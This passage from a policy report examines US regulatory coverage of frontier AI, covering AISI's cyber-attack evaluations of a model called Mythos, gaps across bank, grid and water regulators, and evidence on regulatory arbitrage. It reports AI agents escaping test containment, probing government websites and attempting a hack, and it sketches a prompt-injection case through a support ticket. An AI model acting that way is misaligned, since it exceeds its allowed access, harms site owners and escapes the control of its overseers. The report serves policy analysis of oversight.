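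The other part measured whether a model could complete many such steps in sequence. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos's performance was still improving at that limit.

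Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary computers, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and an energy regulator reassured by the April failure would have been wrong within weeks.

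A bank supervisor could have acted on the April results immediately, because AISI published them. Mythos had been shown to work only against weakly defended networks, so small banks and their software suppliers were the first priority. When the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations at the largest banks that spring, they could have sent the freed-up examiners to smaller firms to check the basics that AISI recommended, such as prompt security updates, strict access controls and thorough logs.

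The results also affect how often examiners should return. AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. At the 4.7-month rate, abilities would double about five times in two years, the shortest interval between examiners' visits to a technology supplier in the American programme.

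AISI explicitly directed Mythos to attack during the evaluation, so a supervisor could not have learned from the results how well Anthropic's safeguards would stop a criminal who asked for the same thing. The results also did not show whether any particular bank used the model safely.

Banking agencies would probably be wrong to run small versions of such tests themselves, because an agency with a modest budget could easily conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. AISI warned in July that tests using little computing power can understate a model's cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

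### What auditors found at the financial regulators

It is hard to say how many people at the American bank regulators understand AI, partly because the regulators have not kept good records. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the technology skills of five agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC. FedScoop reported that AI and machine learning were among the skills the agencies did not track comprehensively. The OCC had also failed to monitor progress towards its workforce goals. According to GAO, four of the five agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the OCC, aimed to use technology to supervise better but had no measures of whether they were succeeding. The agencies indicated that they would act on GAO's recommendations, so their records may be better now.

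GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) singled out the credit union regulator, the NCUA, for giving its staff and credit unions too little detail on how to manage the risks of models, including AI. The NCUA also lacked the power to examine technology suppliers. In March 2026 it told GAO that it had launched a web page of AI resources. GAO found that the page was not detailed guidance and left its recommendation open. Examiners at the other three banking agencies also have no detailed guidance on generative AI.

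The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which the July plan would have put above a new AI regulator, has lost experienced people too. In May and June 2025 GAO interviewed 61 SEC employees about that year's departures, and 33 said colleagues had left with unique knowledge or specialist expertise. The departing employees' expertise was mostly in securities, but an agency short of its own specialists is poorly equipped to take on a new subject.

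None of these audits tested whether an examiner can spot an unsafe use of AI at a bank. Examiners asked sensible questions in 2026 about shutdown plans, data access and subcontractors. Weak records and missing guidance make the quality of the follow-up more likely to depend on which examiner a bank gets.

### Is the Treasury competent to lead?

Critics of the June order object that it made departments with cyber expertise mere consultants to the Treasury. The Brennan Center accepts that the Treasury understands the threats to banking but says the department lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI.

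The complaint applies more to Gold Eagle than to the model tests, which the Treasury leads jointly with the NSA and CISA. CAISI's lack of a leading role in the tests is the stranger omission, because it had run dozens of evaluations.

Bessent's defence was that banks have the strongest cybersecurity departments and that "the rest of industry can learn from them". This is probably true of the largest banks. But the expertise is in the banks, not the Treasury, and it is mainly in defending networks. That helps with advising other companies on patching and recovery, but is much less useful to a Treasury official deciding whether a new model is unusually good at hacking or whether a jailbreak is serious.

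Mullin's better defence was to tell Congress that the Treasury was working with CISA and could draw on its tools. A coordinator does not need to employ every specialist, and Gold Eagle already depends largely on other organisations' staff and systems. FedScoop reported that Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne saw the clearinghouse as part of a lasting system for coordination and compared it to an information-sharing centre in the administration's 2025 AI plan. That plan fits awkwardly with the Treasury's role, however, because IFP describes the proposed centre as a project of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director.

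Borrowing people is legally simple, since federal agencies can lend staff to one another and a separate scheme covers temporary assignments from some outside organisations. IFP considers both stopgaps that would not meet even CAISI's minimum needs. It is unclear how many specialists the Treasury has borrowed for its AI work. CISA and CAISI, two obvious lenders, are short of people, and each tester they lend leaves a gap in an agency that the Treasury also relies on for advice.

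Shared test results would reach more people than a few secondments could. CAISI already convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government that gives feedback on its evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among its partners. The list is incomplete, but it does not include the Treasury or the banking agencies.

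The Treasury should see results from the classified tests it helps design, but passing them on to bank examiners is harder. An examiner needs a security clearance to read a classified result and cannot cite it to a banker without one. A short unclassified summary like AISI's would be more useful for everyday supervision.

The banking agencies already examine large technology suppliers jointly, so one agency's specialists can serve all the agencies. This is a good way to spread skill in judging how firms use AI. But everyone on these teams comes from a bank regulator, and no public record shows CAISI or NSA testers joining one. A good first case for a joint team would be a supplier that builds a frontier model into its banking software, because the examiners would understand what the software does in the bank and the testers would know how to attack the model.

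Pay limits all these arrangements. IFP's estimates assume that a technical specialist earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. Thomas, who proposed a FINRA-style body for AI, put the annual cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million, almost three times as much. NIST can pay senior researchers above the ordinary cap, and the federal banking agencies set their own pay scales, which are generally higher. They can compete for security specialists who might otherwise join a bank, but rarely for the people who build frontier models.

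To attract staff, AISI advertises early access to models, ample computing power and direct influence on government, and it has recruited from the leading developers.

HM Treasury lacks AI testers of its own, so it funds them elsewhere. Its *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find software flaws across the economy, much as Gold Eagle is meant to. Britain also shares individual specialists. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was already advising the prime minister when the government made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

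## Which AI risks no regulator covers, and where firms can choose their regulator

A specialist who can judge a frontier model still needs a legal right to examine it. In the United States in December 2026, that right depends mostly on who is using the model. A coverage gap is a risk or a firm that no regulator has both the power and the means to oversee. The same model can be closely supervised at one customer and fall into a coverage gap at another.

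### One model in six places

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and uses it in its own research for several months before releasing it. Five organisations then buy it for the same job, as an agent that reads security alerts and installs software patches. They are a national bank, a federal credit union, a mortgage lender that is not a bank, a company that runs high-voltage lines, and a water utility that serves 20,000 people.

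| Where the model runs | Who may examine | What they can demand | What they cannot demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | Any record, answers under oath, repair of serious faults | A say in how the developer trains or releases the model |
| Federal credit union | NCUA | Records and repairs from the credit union | Anything from the developer |
| Non-bank mortgage lender | State licensing agencies; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Records on lending and, in some states, on data security | Bank-style federal checks on its financial soundness |
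| Power company | NERC's auditors and FERC staff | Proof that it meets each cybersecurity standard | Protection against dangers that no standard covers |
| Water utility | EPA and state inspectors | Certified risk assessments; urgent repairs in an emergency | Compliance with a general cybersecurity standard, because none exists |
| Developer, before release | No federal body on a regular basis | Documents in an investigation; safety reports under state law | A delay until independent tests are finished |

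The non-bank lender must still follow the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which requires it to keep a written security programme and to report a breach that affects 500 or more customers. But the FTC does not send examiners on a regular schedule, and usually opens an investigation after something has gone wrong.

Suppose an update makes the agent obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a support ticket. An OCC examiner might notice this at the bank and, if the likely financial harm is serious enough, require a repair. An NCUA examiner might find the same fault at the credit union but could not question the developer about it. An auditor at the power company would check who had authorised the agent's access and could find that authorisation in order. Probably nobody would inspect the agent at the water utility.

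The OCC keeps its findings confidential, so the utility would not learn of the flaw from the bank's examination. Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, could warn all five customers, but only if someone chose to report the flaw.

Some of these gaps need a new law and others need staff. The NCUA has trained examiners but has lacked power over technology suppliers since 2001. New York's AI office will have powers over developers from January, but it hired its first full-time employee only in September.

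### Which risks have a regulator with binding power

Regulators cover the victim's defences against cyberattack better than they cover any other AI risk. Bank examiners and grid auditors can make firms fix weak defences, and prosecutors can charge the attacker. But the classified tests of new models' hacking ability are voluntary for developers. The Department of Commerce did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it used an export-control power whose reach no court has tested.

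No existing sectoral regulator clearly covers biological misuse. A banking or energy regulator has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. A federal programme registers and inspects laboratories that possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, but it does not cover a model that only gives advice about them. The June executive order does not close this gap, because it defines a covered frontier model by its cyber abilities alone. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the order's testing framework, although the Department of Commerce's testing centre could still examine it if the developer agreed.

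State laws do cover biological risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that publishes a framework for biological risks and then ignores it can face a lawsuit. But none of these laws requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model. The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers, including the power to have a model withdrawn from the European market.

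When an AI agent acts outside its instructions, whether a regulator covers the incident depends on whose agent it is. A bank must answer to its examiners if its own agent sends payments that nobody approved. But no regulator has a standing duty to check how a developer contained an agent that escaped from a test.

A developer's internal use of its own models is even harder to supervise. A model can write code and run experiments for months, with wide access to the company's systems, before any customer sees it. California receives confidential summaries of large developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use, and New York will receive them from January, but neither state can send an examiner to check them.

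A state can require a large developer to assess a model before publishing its weights, but control largely ends once people can download them, because nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic could obey the Commerce letter within hours because its models ran on computers it controlled. American export rules generally do not cover software that is already public. Bank examiners can still oversee how a bank uses a downloaded model, but criminal users have no such supervisor, which leaves only the police to deal with them.

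### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and data from the Census Bureau, which is part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials, entered accounts, reached non-public information or changed anything.

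The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported a more worrying case, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found unexpected activity on other federal and state sites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

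The SEC and Census pages were open to anyone, so this was not a theft of government data. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research. More importantly, The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reported that the incidents took place without the company's knowledge. Sam Altman linked the company's review to its agents' internet access during training and evaluation. A model may have no customers at these stages, and so no customer's regulator to ask about it.

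No regulator was responsible for preventing the incident. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to secure their websites, but it has no such power over the company whose agents visit them. The SEC supervises securities markets, and an agent's visit to its website does not entitle it to inspect the developer's test environment.

Prosecutors could consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It generally applies only if someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Reading a public page probably does not meet that test, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI intended the attempt on the Education website. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that existing law may offer no clear answer. Lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to rely on the act, the FTC's rules or new legislation.

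The FTC came closest to regulating how developers contain AI agents. It can demand documents when it suspects unfair or deceptive business practices, and by October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped agents. But it has no rule on containment, so it would first have to argue that a developer's poor containment was unfair or that the company had misled people about it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was already in force, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that it did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The law probably did not cover the milder activity on government sites either, since Altman called the break-in the most severe event OpenAI had seen. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and State Senator Scott Wiener told Pho that the narrower scope was a mistake.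 OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The state's attorney general had other powers, and subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). A subpoena can obtain records that a company would rather withhold, but it starts with a suspicion about past events, whereas a bank examiner needs no suspicion and returns the following year.

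On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the incidents OpenAI had disclosed in July and asked for the agents' logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August without releasing them. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" and wrote that it revealed improper sandboxing, meaning the company had not properly isolated its tests. An individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to hand over its logs, but an OCC examiner could have demanded them if the agents had belonged to a national bank.

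*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that by December House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. The Republicans have a point about break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face, which prosecutors and the FTC can at least investigate. But stricter enforcement would still leave nobody to inspect a developer's containment before an agent escaped.

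### Four ways to reach a weaker regulator

Coverage gaps also matter because firms can move into them. Regulatory arbitrage means structuring a business, or choosing its legal form or location, so that it falls under a weaker regulator or none. It is often lawful, and a firm may make the same change for other reasons, such as lower costs.

A firm can choose its legal form, which affects who regulates it. A mortgage lender that takes no deposits needs no bank charter, so it can let an AI agent approve loans without facing OCC examiners. It must still obey lending law and answer to state agencies, some of which examine technology more closely than others.

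A firm can also move the work to a supplier that its regulator cannot examine. This helps credit unions more than banks, because bank regulators may be able to examine an outside AI company and the credit union regulator cannot.

Developers can't easily avoid the new state laws by relocating. To escape New York's law, a developer would have to keep its model out of the state, and few large developers could afford to lose that market. California's market is even larger, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will have effects elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

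When a firm runs a downloaded model in-house, regulators have no supplier to examine. A bank that does this gains little regulatory freedom, because examiners can still inspect its own use of the model. It also loses the developer's monitoring for misuse. For a firm with no examiner, that monitoring may have been the only outside check on how it used the model.

No public case appears to show a firm using any of these routes to escape scrutiny of its AI. Banks do run downloaded models, but low cost and the wish to keep data on their own computers are enough to explain this. In the closest example, Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold a new model that could handle images as well as text from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation there. But Meta gave up European customers rather than serving them from a place with a weaker regulator. Regulatory arbitrage in AI remains mostly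 a prediction, and the evidence for it comes from finance.

### The same bank under two examiners

It is difficult to prove that one bank regulator is more lenient than another. If banks under state supervision get better ratings, the examiners may be generous, or safer banks may prefer state supervision. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used a 1994 law that led state and federal examiners to take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule did not depend on the bank's condition, so the researchers could compare how two regulators rated the same bank under the same rules.

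In confidential examination ratings from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. The federal share was 69% for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

The ratings affected how banks behaved. During federal turns, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns, but their lending did not grow more slowly. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures. The researchers found that state examiners worried more about the local economy and had fewer resources, but they found no evidence of corruption.

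The state supervisors' association strongly disputed these conclusions, but it could not challenge the method because it lacked comparable access to the ratings. CSBS (2018) instead pointed to Washington Mutual, a federally supervised lender and the largest American bank ever to fail, and argued that federal agencies had treated the largest institutions most inconsistently. The study mostly concerns small banks, so this is a fair warning against assuming that federal supervision is generally strict. However, the argument does not explain why the same small bank received worse ratings whenever a federal examiner came.

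The finding about management is probably the most relevant to AI. Examiners have no settled standard for a bank's use of agents, so they rely heavily on judgement. Two examiners could read the same guidance and disagree about whether an agent should be allowed to change payment software.

### What happened when banks switched

Agarwal and colleagues measured how regulators differed when the bank had not chosen which one would visit. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, studied banks that changed regulators by switching between national and state charters. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about two thirds of those that switched got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about a third of those that kept their charter.

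These figures alone do not prove that the new regulator was lenient, because regulators are supposed to turn away weak applicants. Rezende therefore used differences in regulators' fees, which give banks a reason to switch unrelated to their safety, and still found an improvement in ratings. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, which suggests that their new ratings were too high.

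Colonial Bank, for example, moved to a state charter in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to lower its rating, and it failed the following year.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) became the best-known regulator of this kind before the financial crisis. It was a Treasury bureau that supervised savings institutions, or thrifts, and was funded by their fees. In November 2006 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, announced it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion in assets to a thrift charter. Countrywide said it wanted a single regulator that focused on housing. An executive at another thrift called the OTS "a little more relaxed" in American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006).

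But the same article reports that Citigroup had decided earlier that year to move $174 billion from thrift charters to its national bank, and that Capital One was also leaving thrift supervision for most of its retail bank. A lenient regulator therefore does not attract every firm. It may especially attract firms whose riskiest business it regulates least strictly, which would make the problem worse than the total amount of money moving suggests.

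The insurer AIG came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) by buying a small savings institution, according to ProPublica. The institution had only $1.1 billion in assets in 2010, the OTS (2010) told investigators, but because AIG owned it, the agency oversaw AIG's huge holding company. The official who had led that oversight later admitted missing the possible effect of the credit-default swaps (a form of insurance against unpaid debts) that nearly destroyed AIG. Congress voted to abolish the OTS in 2010.

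### When lending left the banks

A firm can also leave banking supervision completely. Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru studied shadow banks, meaning lenders that do not take deposits, in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). These lenders' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

The study covers four changes that made mortgage lending more burdensome for banks, including higher capital requirements and the transfer of thrifts from the OTS to the OCC. These changes affected some places more than others because local banks differed in their exposure. Where the burden rose most, banks made fewer loans and non-bank lenders filled part of the gap. In the study's economic model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the non-banks' growth and technology for 30%. The local comparisons are stronger evidence than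 these percentages, which depend on the model's assumptions.

A bank is still unlikely to give up its charter to avoid questions about an AI agent. Capital requirements affect how much a bank can earn on every loan, while an AI examination takes some staff time and perhaps leads to a few repairs. AI scrutiny would matter more to new lenders still choosing a legal form, or to banks already close to giving up their charters.

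AI developers have a stronger reason than banks to choose their regulator, because a delay of several months can cost a developer much of a new model's commercial value. They cannot currently choose among federal regulators, but the proposal for several private bodies, each covering a different risk, could give them a choice. If those bodies depended on members' fees, as the OTS depended on fees from banks, they too would have a reason to compete for members. New York's scheme avoids this because a large developer that serves the state has to pay the state's AI office and cannot choose a different regulator.

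### When a second regulator helps

The usual argument for a single AI regulator is that divided oversight lets firms choose their regulator and leaves some risks that no agency covers. A single regulator can also be wrong, and a firm it treats unfairly has no other regulator to go to. Defenders of America's divided banking system argue that state examiners know local conditions, federal examiners have a broader view, and each can correct the other.

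Sector knowledge is a strong reason to keep several regulators for AI. The agent in the opening example does the same work for the bank and the power company. Customers may never notice if it restarts the bank's reporting server on a Sunday night, but restarting a substation controller could cut off a town's electricity. A specialist in AI models might reasonably approve the agent for both jobs, while a grid engineer would want a person to approve every restart.

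The argument about catching errors depends on how the agencies share the work. Before the rotation that Agarwal and colleagues studied, state and federal examiners both oversaw the same banks in every period. Once they began taking turns, supervision became more lenient. A lenient examiner could undo some of a strict examiner's work, and the strict examiner had to wait a year or more to return. This evidence favours joint examinations over rotation.

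Washington Mutual failed even though two federal agencies oversaw it. The OTS was its main regulator, and the FDIC insured its deposits. OTS examiners repeatedly found weak lending standards and poor controls, but the agency rated the bank satisfactory until 2008 and took no formal enforcement action. The bank's fees made up 12 to 15% of the OTS's budget, according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, and the agency's director called the bank his "biggest constituent".

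The FDIC noticed the danger and asked to take part in examinations every year from 2005 to 2008, but the OTS resisted. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) traces the dispute to an agreement between the agencies. The FDIC had to show that the bank was risky before it could get access, but it needed access to show this. The OTS also believed that the FDIC could rely on its work. The FDIC had its own enforcement powers but did not use them because the procedure was cumbersome. The two agencies agreed on a lower rating seven days before the bank failed.

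A second regulator is therefore most useful when it can get the evidence itself and act on it without the first regulator's permission. In September, Transluce could check OpenAI's agents independently because the agents had left traces on the open web, and it reported details to the company. But as a private lab, it could not order OpenAI to change anything.

Divided oversight becomes dangerous when each agency skips its own checks because another has given approval. This could easily happen with AI. A bank examiner may assume that a model is safe to use because government specialists have tested it, although those tests do not cover whether the bank has given its agent too many passwords. The specialists may assume that each customer's regulator will check how that customer uses the model, which is reasonable for the national bank in the example but probably false for the water utility.
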